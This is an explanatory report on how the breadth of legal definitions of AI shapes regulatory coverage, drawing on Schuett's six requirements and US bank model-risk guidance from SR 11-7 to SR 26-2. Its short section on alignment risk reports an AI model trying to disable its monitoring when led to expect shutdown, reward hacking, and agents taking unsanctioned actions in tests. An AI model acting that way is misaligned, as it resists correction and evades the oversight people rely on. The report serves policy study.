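# How Broad and Narrow Legal Definitions of AI Affect Safety Coverage and Compliance

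## What a legal definition of AI decides

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the clause in a statute, regulation or supervisory guideline that determines which systems the rest of the text applies to. Such clauses are hard to write because people use the term for programs as different as game players, text generators and tools that diagnose eye disease, and computer scientists have never agreed on one meaning. Broad definitions cover most software that turns data into a prediction or a decision, including decades-old statistical methods. Narrow definitions cover only certain techniques, certain uses or the most powerful systems. The choice affects which systems get checked, how much the checks cost, and how much a company gains by describing its product as something else.

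U.S. federal law contains a broad definition of AI. Section 9401(3) of title 15, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter, defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A second sentence adds that such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to "formulate options for information or action". Under the first sentence alone, a sales forecast in a spreadsheet would qualify. The second sentence narrows the definition a little, but a simple regression (a line fitted to past data) would probably still qualify.

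The first sentence is almost identical to a definition published in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read over 80 official documents, and traced most regulatory definitions, and their ambiguities, back to the OECD's work. Even a definition broad enough to cover a spreadsheet can have gaps. The OECD's definition lists three kinds of output, and content is not one of them, so it arguably leaves out systems that generate pictures or text, as O'Shaughnessy (2022) pointed out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*. The EU's law adds content to the list.

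A law's reach depends much more on how it defines AI than on the term it uses. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term by reference to section 9401(3) (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so it covers the same systems as the old one. The law firm Wiley advised clients that the reach of federal law will not change until Congress amends the statutes (Wiley, 2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*). Such amendments could follow, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

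### Scope and tiers

A rule on AI usually has a scope definition, which determines whether the rule applies to a system, and further clauses that divide the covered systems into categories with different duties. This division is called tiering when the categories are based on importance or risk. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, starts by defining an "AI system". As O'Shaughnessy describes it, the Act then applies measures ranging from codes of conduct to bans, depending on whether the risk of a use is minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. Bank supervisors use a similar approach for the quantitative methods they call "models". A legislature can reasonably adopt a broad scope definition if the tiers impose few or no requirements on most of the covered systems.

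President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took its broad definition of AI from section 9401(3) but also defined a much smaller class within it, the "dual-use foundation model". To belong to this class, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A sales-forecasting model and a leading chatbot could both count as AI under the order, but only the chatbot could also count as a dual-use foundation model.

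Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act applied its duties to "high impact systems" but left the definition of that phrase to later regulations. Legal scholars objected, and the bill never passed, as *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) recounts. Elsewhere, definitions exist, but mostly in documents that impose no duties on the firms they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. It finds that three-quarters of their binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and that the definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy papers.

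A definition can also determine who has a legal duty. Many laws distinguish an AI model, the trained program, from the AI system that a company builds around it. In a Chinese case cited by Sun and colleagues, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, over its obscene output. The court attributed the fault to the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components of the app had drawn out the behaviour. A jurisdiction that drew the line between model and system differently might have held another company responsible.

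### What a definition can turn on

Drafters build scope definitions, and the tiers inside them, from a fairly small stock of features:

- Technique: how engineers built the system, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.
- Function: what the system puts out, such as the predictions, recommendations and decisions of section 9401(3).
- Degree of human involvement: whether a person makes the final decision or the system does.
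- Field of use: where people put the system to work, such as hiring, lending or policing.
- Training compute: how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) went into training; a Californian law of 2025 draws its line at 10^26.
- Capability: what the system can do, such as handle physical objects, break into computers or evade its operators' control.
- Type of company: who develops the system, whatever the properties of any one model.

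Some of these features become outdated faster than others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating by company because thresholds on models were already out of date. Developers had begun to use large-scale reinforcement learning on language models after their initial training, which produced the "reasoning" models. Thresholds set before that change would have missed these models, even though they were plainly among the most capable of their time.

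### Schuett's six requirements

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, later revised to cover the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act) proposes six requirements for choosing among such features. A legal definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation given the rule's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. It must be precise, so that anyone can determine clearly whether a given case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort and only the information that people typically have, and flexible enough to survive technical progress.

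The requirements differ in legal weight. The rule against over-inclusion comes from the principle of proportionality, which the EU's treaties state and American constitutional law recognises in some areas. The rule against under-inclusion comes from the idea that a regulation should achieve its objectives. Precision and understandability rest on the EU principle of legal certainty and on the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are matters of good legislative practice, so a definition that lacks them is badly drafted but not legally defective.

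Schuett concluded that legislators should not use the word "AI" to set the scope of a rule. Existing definitions cover game-playing programs that do not need regulation. Some also miss dangerous systems. For example, defining AI as a machine that achieves its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Many definitions are also vague because they explain "intelligence" by comparison with human intelligence, itself a disputed idea, or replace it with "goal", which is no easier to define. He recommended that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and define its sources, which he grouped into techniques, applications (fields of use) and capabilities. The table gives his judgements, which he calls subjective, on whether each kind of definition meets each requirement.

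| Requirement | The term "AI" | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

He anticipated the reply that courts often deal with vague words. He answered that some words are vaguer than others and "AI" is among the vaguest, and that judges would face the same problem as legislators because they would have to build up a definition case by case. To the objection that the EU's own draft used a single definition of AI, he replied that the term was an "empty shell" and that the substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses.

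The table supports part of his argument, because definitions by source of risk are more precise and easier to apply. But no column passes on under-inclusion, and his remedy does not help there. He proposed combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition removes systems from the rule, which reduces over-inclusion but leaves under-inclusion the same or makes it worse. If a vendor trained the same product by another method, the rule would not cover it, even if police used it in the same way.

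Changes like these, which leave the risk much the same, are relabelling. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) looks for such loopholes in the EU's definition, which several scholars call broad. It argues that even this definition's separate elements, such as "machine-based" and a design for some degree of autonomy, give firms ways to avoid coverage.

### The case for one broad definition

There is also evidence against broad definitions. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) tested proposed laws from the United States, Britain, the EU and Brazil against examples of AI techniques, ordinary software and work from other fields, to see which the laws would cover. No proposal scored as appropriate for regulation. The only ordinary software that one American bill exempted was "passive computing infrastructure", and the EU draft covered all optimisation methods, much of which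 is plain mathematics.

But Bezerra and colleagues fault a definition for covering things that are not AI, while Schuett faults it for covering things that do not need the regulation. The two tests give different results for a simple formula that harms people. O'Shaughnessy gives an example from 2020, when British school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and regulators used an algorithm to work out grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The algorithm used old-fashioned statistics but raised the same problems of bias that people associate with complex systems, and senior civil servants resigned after pupils and parents complained. A law against unfair automated decisions that left out this algorithm would be under-inclusive, even if computer scientists would not call its method AI.

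Leaving simple tools out of a definition also makes them harder to notice. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) discusses registers, the public lists where governments record the algorithms they use. If a register's definition excludes automation by fixed rules, software that scores citizens or decides who is eligible for a benefit can stay off the list, and people outside the agency lose one way of learning that it exists.

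O'Shaughnessy also describes a counterexample from New York City, where the city council created a task force in 2017 on the city's use of "automated decision systems". One agency complained that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal from overseeing the systems to identifying which ones needed oversight. O'Shaughnessy still recommends a broad scope by default, which regulators should narrow only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms specific to complex algorithms. Legislators would write the broad definition, and agencies, which can revise their rules faster, would write precise ones under it.

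He and Schuett disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both cite the EU's approach as an example of what they want. They differ over systems that nobody anticipated. If legislators define scope by listing sources of risk, a system that the list doesn't cover is outside the law until they amend it. Under a broad definition, that system is already covered, with light duties, and an agency with the power to revise the tiers can move it up. This is an advantage of the broad definition only if such an agency exists and the light duties are light. If coverage alone requires a firm to document and check every tool, Schuett's complaint about over-inclusion fully applies.

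### Purpose and alignment risk

The same definition of AI can be too broad for one rule and too narrow for another, depending on what each rule is for. For example, a law about fairness should cover the British grading formula, but a law about alignment risk should not.

Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, or resists correction. It arises from training, in which developers reward a system for reaching a measurable target. The system may learn to exploit loopholes in the measure ("reward hacking") or to act in ways that keep people from interrupting it. In one early laboratory example listed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), OpenAI's model o1 tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases when testers led it to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal. Schwab and colleagues report that in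 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers described AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Schwab and colleagues add that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it, and that examining a single application does not reveal them. A definition by field of use therefore fits this risk poorly. The 2023 executive order used a definition based on capability instead, and its examples of dangerous tasks included evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

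### An invented example

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented and describe no real firm.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 software tools, 50 of which are dangerous in the sense relevant to the rule. A broad definition of AI covers 800 tools, including 48 of the dangerous ones. A narrow definition covers 100, including 30 of the dangerous ones. The broad definition therefore covers 96% of the dangerous tools and the narrow one 60%, but only 6% of the tools under the broad definition are dangerous, compared with 30% under the narrow one.

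Suppose the firm has enough staff for 200 full reviews. Under the broad definition, if it picks tools at random from the 800, it can expect to review 12 dangerous ones (200 × 6%). Under the narrow definition, it reviews all 100 covered tools, including 30 dangerous ones, and has half its capacity left over. If it keeps the broad definition but first sorts the 800 tools by risk, and 45 of the 48 dangerous ones rank in the top 200, it reviews those 45.

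| Approach | Full reviews | Dangerous tools reviewed | Reviews per dangerous tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, random choice | 200 | 12 (on average) | 16.7 |
| Narrow | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Broad, with tiering | 200 | 45 | 4.4 |

Broad coverage without tiering does worst here, even though it nominally covers nearly everything. If the firm chose tools to review at random, it would need capacity for 500 reviews to find as many dangerous tools as it would under the narrow definition. With tiering, the result depends on how well the firm sorts its tools. If it put only 30 dangerous tools in the top 200, it would do twice as many reviews as under the narrow definition and find the same number of dangerous tools.

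The example assumes that sorting the 800 tools costs nothing, whereas a real firm would have to list and describe them all before ranking any. It also assumes that every full review costs the same and finds any danger. It treats all dangerous tools as equally harmful, but the comparison would change if the worst tool were among the 20 that the narrow definition misses rather than the 30 it catches. It also assumes that the firm reviews only what the rule requires and leaves its tools as they are. If the firm relabeled ten of the 30 dangerous tools so that they fell outside the narrow definition, its reviewers would examine only the other 20.

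## How US bank supervisors defined a "model" from 2011 to 2026

For fifteen years, US banks worked under a broad definition of a "model" that each bank applied to its own tools. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Model risk refers to the losses and bad decisions that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty quantitative method or misuses a sound one. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. The guidance never mentions AI, but it covered many machine-learning systems because its definition of a "model" depends on what a method produces and hardly at all on how engineers built it. Both an economist's formula for house prices and a neural network that predicts which customers will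 default can be models under this definition.

The guidance applied to every bank that the two agencies supervised, though they expected less of small banks with few models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the FDIC did not expect banks with under $1 billion in assets to follow it unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. Credit unions have a separate supervisor with its own model guidance. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that guidance to be limited in scope and detail.

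### The wording

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into "quantitative estimates".

The first phrase covers methods in any form, including a purchased program, a formula in a policy manual or a workbook on one analyst's computer. The second phrase is nearly as broad, since almost any calculation uses a mathematical technique. A bank could argue that the word "and" requires assumptions as well as techniques, which would exclude calculations without assumptions.

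Most of the narrowing comes from the word "estimates". An estimate is a number that could turn out to be wrong even if the bank did the arithmetic correctly. Software that calculates the interest due in June on a fixed-rate loan produces an exact amount, because the amount follows from the contract. Software that calculates the chance that the borrower will miss the June payment produces an estimate. On this reading, only the second program is a model, although it may be the simpler of the two.

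The supervisors added that a model has three components: one that supplies data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that reports the result in a form the business can use. A bank that checked only the processing formula would therefore miss the other two components.

The supervisors' definition also covered methods whose inputs are partly or wholly qualitative, or come from expert judgment, as long as the output is a number. If loan officers grade a company's management from one to five and a formula combines the grades into a credit rating, the bank has a model even though it used no statistical data. A method that turns numbers into words falls outside the definition, even if it uses a lot of mathematics, because it does not produce a quantitative estimate. Few banks had such tools in 2011, but large language models (AI models trained on text to predict what comes next) later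 made this gap important.

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied the guidance, includes a short version of a footnote on approaches that fall outside the definition of a model. Under the footnote, "more qualitative approaches" are outside the guidance's scope but should also be "subject to a rigorous control process", which the footnote does not describe. A bank that classed a tool as a non-model therefore avoided the detailed expectations but could not be sure what its examiners would accept instead.

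The table applies the definition's wording to six tools. The answers are interpretations of the text, and no supervisor has ruled on them in this form.

| Tool | Output | Bank model under the 2011 wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator for interest on a fixed-rate loan | An exact amount | Probably not |
| Formula that predicts loan defaults | A probability | Yes |
| Experts' grades combined into a credit rating | A number | Yes |
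| Fixed rules that flag suspicious payments | A flag | Disputed |
| Language model that drafts emails | Text | Probably not |
| Language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default | A probability | Yes |

The last two rows could describe the same AI model. The definition applies to a method and its output, so the same product can meet it in one use and not in another.

### What coverage brought

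Once a bank decided that a tool was a model, it had to add the tool to its model inventory. The inventory covered models that were in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry was to describe the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks.

The main duty was validation, and the supervisors wanted people with no stake in the result to do most of it. They called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence, so a skilled reviewer whom the trading desk could ignore would not meet the standard.

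The first of validation's three parts was an assessment of the model's conceptual soundness. For a model that predicted which small businesses would default on their loans, validators would read the design documents, check whether the data included borrowers like the bank's own, and compare the method with alternatives. They would also change the inputs slightly. If a 1% change in a firm's revenue doubled its predicted risk of default, the model might be unstable. They would also try extreme values to find the conditions under which the model stopped working.

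The second part, ongoing monitoring, starts when the bank begins using the model. Staff check that the data feeds remain accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the predictions with a benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau, and track overrides, cases where loan officers reject the model's output. If officers override the model often, or if their overrides regularly improve the results, the bank probably needs to revise it.

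The third part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. It includes back-testing, in which validators make this comparison for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The supervisors' example is value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank sets its one-day figure at the 99% level, losses should exceed it on about two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Ten such days would suggest that the model understates the risk. Three in the same week could also indicate a fault, so the supervisors asked banks to check whether these days cluster as well as how many there are.

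If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or to allow it only under tight constraints. It also had to review every model at least once a year. The same principles applied to vendors' products and models built in-house, but if a vendor withheld its code as a trade secret, the bank could rely more on testing the model with varied inputs and comparing it with benchmarks.

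The guidance did include a form of tiering. Banks were to match the rigour of validation to a model's complexity and importance, and a bank where models mattered little could use a simpler framework. But every model needed an inventory entry and a yearly review, so each additional tool that met the definition added at least some work.

### How much work

There are few public figures on that work. Surveys by the consultancies McKinsey and Risk Dynamics, reported in *Model risk governance policy*, found between 100 and 3,000 models per bank among leading global banks. European banks had an average of 8 full-time staff for model risk management and validation per €100 billion of assets, compared with 19 at American banks. These figures date from the 2010s, before banks had generative AI. Reliable figures for the time or cost of one validation, or for banks' backlogs, are even harder to find.

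At the American average, a bank with €1 trillion in assets would have about 190 such staff. If each worked 220 days a year, they could spend an average of 14 working days a year on each of 3,000 models, including validation, monitoring and paperwork, or 42 days on each of 1,000 models. These cases are hypothetical because the surveys do not say which banks had the most models, but the rough calculation shows how much staff time a bank could save by keeping a tool off its list of models.

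Under the 2011 guidance, the yearly review could simply confirm earlier work, and banks were expected to do a full validation only at "some fixed interval". FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the OCC issued a bulletin in 2025 to clarify that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. The OCC probably did so because some banks or examiners had mistaken the yearly review for an annual validation.

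A bank could also avoid the work by not using a model. An article from GARP, a professional association for risk managers, compares two banks facing the same decision. One builds a quantitative model and must document, validate, test and monitor it. The other relies on its staff's judgment, for which the rules are "considerably less onerous". The article argues that using a bad model is usually less dangerous than using none, so regulation was discouraging useful models. The claim that bad models are less dangerous is difficult to test, because banks rarely record the forecasts that people make in their heads. Still, a definition that covers numerical methods but not unaided judgment makes it cheaper for banks to rely on judgment, whether or not that is safer.

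### Spreadsheets, calculators and rule engines

The first disputes over the definition concerned tools much simpler than AI, including spreadsheets. The supervisors did not exempt spreadsheets, and in the passage on monitoring they warned that these and other user-built applications are "particularly prone to model risk" when they generate quantitative estimates. That wording applies regardless of the software used. A spreadsheet is a model if it forecasts branch expenses, but not if it only adds them up. A large bank may have many thousands of both kinds, and someone has to open each file to tell them apart.

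It was harder to say whether rule engines counted as models. The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to watch for money laundering, and many did so with software that applied fixed rules, such as flagging any customer whose cash deposits exceeded a set total in a week. Such software doesn't estimate anything in the ordinary sense, but somebody chose the threshold, and a bad choice either misses criminals or gives investigators too many false alarms.

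According to *Managing Bank Model Risk in the Age of AI*, by the consultancy Capco, when regulators looked more closely at banks' inventories, they told banks to apply the definition to "critical tools" too, even those that did not seem to meet it technically. Anti-money-laundering systems were the best-known examples, and most banks now list theirs as models, whatever the design. In 2021 the agencies issued a joint statement on how the guidance related to these systems.

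Republican members of Congress complained in 2025 that examiners had taken the footnote's "rigorous control process" to mean compliance with the guidance itself, so that banks were building elaborate procedures to validate tools that were not models and had no financial consequence. Capco and the lawmakers largely agree about what happened, which makes their account more credible, although neither counts the tools affected. In practice the definition covered more than its wording suggested, and a bank could not work out its obligations from the text alone.

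The largest spreadsheet failure of the period was JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss in 2012, a year after the guidance. Traders in the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. In January of that year the office had switched to a new value-at-risk model, which roughly halved its reported risk.

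JPMorgan's management task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that staff copied and pasted data between them. One of the calculations was also wrong. The modeller meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, every change came out at half its proper size. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value-at-risk.

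The faulty step was a subtraction and a division, which nobody would call a model on its own. It mattered because it fed an estimate that managers used to limit the traders' risk. This supports the supervisors' decision to count inputs, processing and reporting as one model, and is a reason to be careful about exempting simple arithmetic.

The case is weaker evidence that broad coverage prevents losses. The value-at-risk model clearly met the 2011 definition, and JPMorgan's model reviewers had approved it after noting that the manual process was prone to error. The spreadsheet also did not cause the loss by itself, since the traders chose the positions. McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* describes a loss in the billions at an unnamed bank, possibly JPMorgan. That bank detected the risk, but because it had governed and validated its risk model poorly, it only adjusted its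 control settings and kept its investment strategy.

### AI assistants as "productivity tools"

Generative AI extended the dispute over what counts as a model to much more capable software. WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* reports that by 2026 banks were using generative AI to write emails, assess credit risk and predict which trades would fail to settle, and that executives had to decide whether applications built on large language models were models for risk purposes.

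In April 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported that only two of 13 banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, put language models through validation by default, according to the summary on its *Risk Management* page. The other eleven, including Citi and JPMorgan, took a flexible approach that depended on the level of risk. A later Risk.net commentary, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), reports that most banks skipped validation for Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, and for other generative AI applications by classifying them as productivity tools. This let them deploy the software quickly.

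The survey shows that large banks under the same supervisors, reading the same definition, took opposite default positions on the same type of product. The sample is small, at thirteen banks. The survey also does not show that eleven banks validated nothing, because a bank with a flexible approach might leave Copilot unvalidated and still validate a language model that helps decide on loans.

The banks that chose the label had a reasonable textual argument. The definition requires a quantitative estimate, and an assistant that summarises a meeting produces words. Although the underlying language model calculates probabilities for the next word, which are quantitative estimates, the bank never sees them. It uses the summary, and the supervisors defined the reporting component as the one that produces useful business information.

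Bankers more often made a practical argument. "You cannot validate a foundation model," the head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, referring to an AI model that serves as the base for many products. Such models are difficult to validate at every stage. Reviewers cannot readily assess the design, because the developer keeps much of the training data and method secret. They learn less than usual from changing an input slightly when the same question can produce different answers. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results, but a task such as summarizing a meeting has no single correct result. The consultancy iason (2026), in its overview of a paper on the subject, adds that these systems can change continuously without any formal redevelopment. The product a bank uses may therefore differ from the one it tested a few months earlier.

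Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk executive at Citi, argued the opposite in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026. He proposed that banks formally classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as a model, and validate them before deployment. He accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense and that checks on them cannot be exhaustive. But classification, he argues, would require someone to record and manage the risks particular to generative AI, especially opacity and hallucination (fluent but false statements). He would also add controls such as a library of approved prompts and human review of outputs, and he calls human review the "single most important control" against risks like hallucination. Sharma writes that his recommendation on classification rests on real-time testing, but he did not publish the results because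 they are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much his proposal would catch.

The 2011 text gives him some support. If a bank could not properly validate a model before use, because of scarce data or for other reasons, it was to document this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. Difficulty of validation was therefore a reason to restrict a model and watch it closely, but it did not affect whether the tool met the definition. The banker's argument about what validation can achieve and Sharma's about what belongs on the list can both be right.

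Some specialists also thought the technical obstacles were smaller than the banker suggested. Joe Breeden, president of the Model Risk Managers' International Association, distinguishes general language models from systems that retrieve passages from a fixed collection of documents and answer from them. Reviewers can check these retrieval systems with techniques close to the traditional ones, because they know which documents the answer should come from. General models, which most teams try first because they are easier to set up, are much harder to check. Wells Fargo's head of model risk believed he had found a way to validate large language models, according to Risk.net's *The bank quant who wants to stop GenAI hallucinating*.

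Validating every new application of a language model by default could add greatly to the work of banks' validators, and much of that work would be on tools that tidy up emails. Risk.net describes banks as facing hundreds if not thousands of these new applications, while the older surveys found at most 3,000 models of all kinds at a bank.

Whether the productivity label merely renamed a model depends on how employees used the tool. If they used Copilot only to draft messages, the software was probably outside the definition of a model and the label was fair. If an analyst used it to project a borrower's cash flow and copied the figure into a loan file, the bank was relying on a quantitative estimate from a method that nobody had validated. Because a general assistant can be used for either task, a bank that labels the whole product may never learn of the second use. The OCC had tried to address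 this in its August 2021 handbook for examiners, under which the controls on an AI tool should match the risk of the function it supports, whether or not the bank classes it as a model.

Banks can also use "productivity tool" as the name of a risk tier. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) wrote to an international standard-setter that banks expect less explainability from "low-risk productivity tools" than from systems used for credit decisions or customer service. A bank that uses the term this way can keep the assistant in its inventory, with an owner and a light review, and move it to a higher tier if people start using it for something more serious. If the bank instead uses the term to take the assistant out of scope, it may have no routine way to notice that change. Public reports do not show how many of the eleven banks took each approach, and nobody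 appears to have published a comparison of errors between banks that validated their assistants and banks that did not.

### The campaign for repeal

In April 2025, the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a lobby group for large banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7. When the White House asked that autumn which federal rules were holding back AI, BPI replied that SR 11-7 was the wrong standard for AI whose output can vary from one run to the next, because it relied on older validation methods that do not suit generative or agentic AI. BPI also reported that some of its members had trouble with examiners who did not appreciate the benefits and risks of particular uses, which made banks hesitant to adopt AI. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) also reports BPI's warning that outdated supervision was slowing the introduction of anti-fraud tools.

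Other trade groups asked for less. The American Bankers Association wanted the agencies to update the guidance, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation*. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to banks, non-banks and their service providers.

The opponents also had a legal argument based on the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and gives it a limited time to overturn them. The supervisors had issued SR 11-7 as guidance and had not sent it to Congress. In October 2019 GAO concluded that it was a rule under the act, as ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019) reported. The Republican lawmakers who backed repeal in November 2025 cited this finding and objected that examiners had kept applying the guidance anyway.

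Central Banking's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that senior model risk executives at American banks, some of them at BPI's own member banks, disagreed with the lobby group's call for repeal and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. Both sides had interests at stake, since BPI speaks for the banks that pay for validation, and the guidance gave these executives much of their authority to refuse a model that a business unit wanted. Still, the executives knew the burden firsthand, and their opposition is evidence that not everyone in the industry regarded it as waste.

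On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which defines a model more narrowly and excludes generative AI from its scope. The change seems to have surprised the banks. In Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, one model risk executive said everybody was "in a state of mass confusion" about what to do next.

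## The narrower US bank definition of 2026 and its exclusion of generative AI

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued SR 26-2, and the OCC sent the same text to its banks as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies kept the basic structure of the 2011 definition but changed several words and added two exclusions. In a footnote, they also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, such as using software or making payments, over several steps towards a goal.

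### The new wording

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model is a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns input data into quantitative estimates with the help of theories from statistics, economics or finance. The word "complex" is new. The 2011 definition also covered methods that applied mathematical theories or "techniques, and assumptions", but the agencies removed these terms.

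The agencies do not define "complex". They also treat complexity as a source of model risk, so a bank now considers it twice, first to decide whether a tool is a model and then to decide how risky the model is. Suppose a bank sets credit limits with a regression on two variables, income and existing debt. The regression was a model under the 2011 wording, and its simplicity justified lighter checks. The bank can argue under the 2026 wording that the regression is too simple to be a model, however much money depends on it.

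Removing "mathematical" from the definition matters for methods that have little theory behind them. A bank might estimate the interest rate on seven-year loans by drawing a smooth curve through the published rates for five and ten years. This mathematical technique produces an estimate, so it met the 2011 definition, but whether it applies a financial theory is debatable. Machine learning could have raised the same doubt, since a program can learn to predict defaults without any theory of why people default. The agencies removed that doubt by stating that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

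The first of the two exclusions covers simple arithmetic, "such as those found within spreadsheets". Banks therefore don't have to argue over workbooks that only add up expenses. But the 2011 guidance treated the data, processing and reporting as parts of one model, and the agencies left that passage out in 2026. A bank could now class a spreadsheet step as excluded arithmetic even though a model depends on it. This creates a risk of errors like JPMorgan's in 2012, when a faulty subtraction and division fed its value-at-risk model. A careful validator would probably still find such an error, because the agencies continue to describe validation as covering a model's construction and the quality of its inputs.

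The other exclusion covers deterministic rule-based software, which always gives the same answer to the same input, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its "design or use". Whether a rule is excluded can therefore depend on how it was chosen. If compliance officers decide from experience to flag weekly cash deposits above $8,000, the rule is outside the definition. The exclusion may not apply to an identical rule if an analyst chose $8,000 because only 1% of past customers deposited more. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems, so banks that listed such systems as models because examiners pressed them to now have only the general definition to guide them.

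The table compares the two definitions. As with the 2011 wording, the answers are interpretations of the text.

| Tool | 2011 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator for interest on a fixed-rate loan | Probably not a model | Not a model |
| Machine-learning program that predicts defaults | Model | Model |
| Regression on two variables that predicts defaults | Model | Depends on "complex" |
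| Experts' grades combined into a credit rating | Model | Unclear |
| Payment alerts with limits set by judgment | Disputed | Not a model |
| Payment alerts with limits set by statistics | Disputed | Possibly a model |
| Language model that drafts emails | Probably not a model | Outside the guidance |
| Language model that estimates a borrower's chance of default | Model | Outside the guidance |

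### From a test of output to a test of technique

The last row shows the largest change for AI. The 2011 definition depended on a method's output, but the 2026 footnote excludes generative AI based on its technique, regardless of output. A loan officer could get the same figure from a regression or a language model and use it the same way, but only the regression could fall under the guidance.

The exclusion gives banks a reason to switch to generative AI. A bank that replaces its model for predicting loan defaults with instructions to a language model moves the estimate outside the guidance, even though the new method is harder to check and the loans are the same. It is not known whether any bank has done this, and a bank would have good reasons not to, such as the need for stable answers. The exclusion also settles the argument over assistants like Copilot, at least for this guidance, so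 a bank no longer has to call one a productivity tool to keep it out of validation.

Many products mix techniques. Suppose a language model extracts revenue and debt from a company's accounts and passes these figures to a conventional model that estimates default risk. The guidance covers the default model but not the language model. Validators of the default model should still assess its inputs, so they would have reason to check how often the language model misreads a number. If the language model estimated default risk itself, they would have no covered model to start from. The guidance does not define "generative" or "agentic", which leaves banks to decide what is excluded in harder cases.

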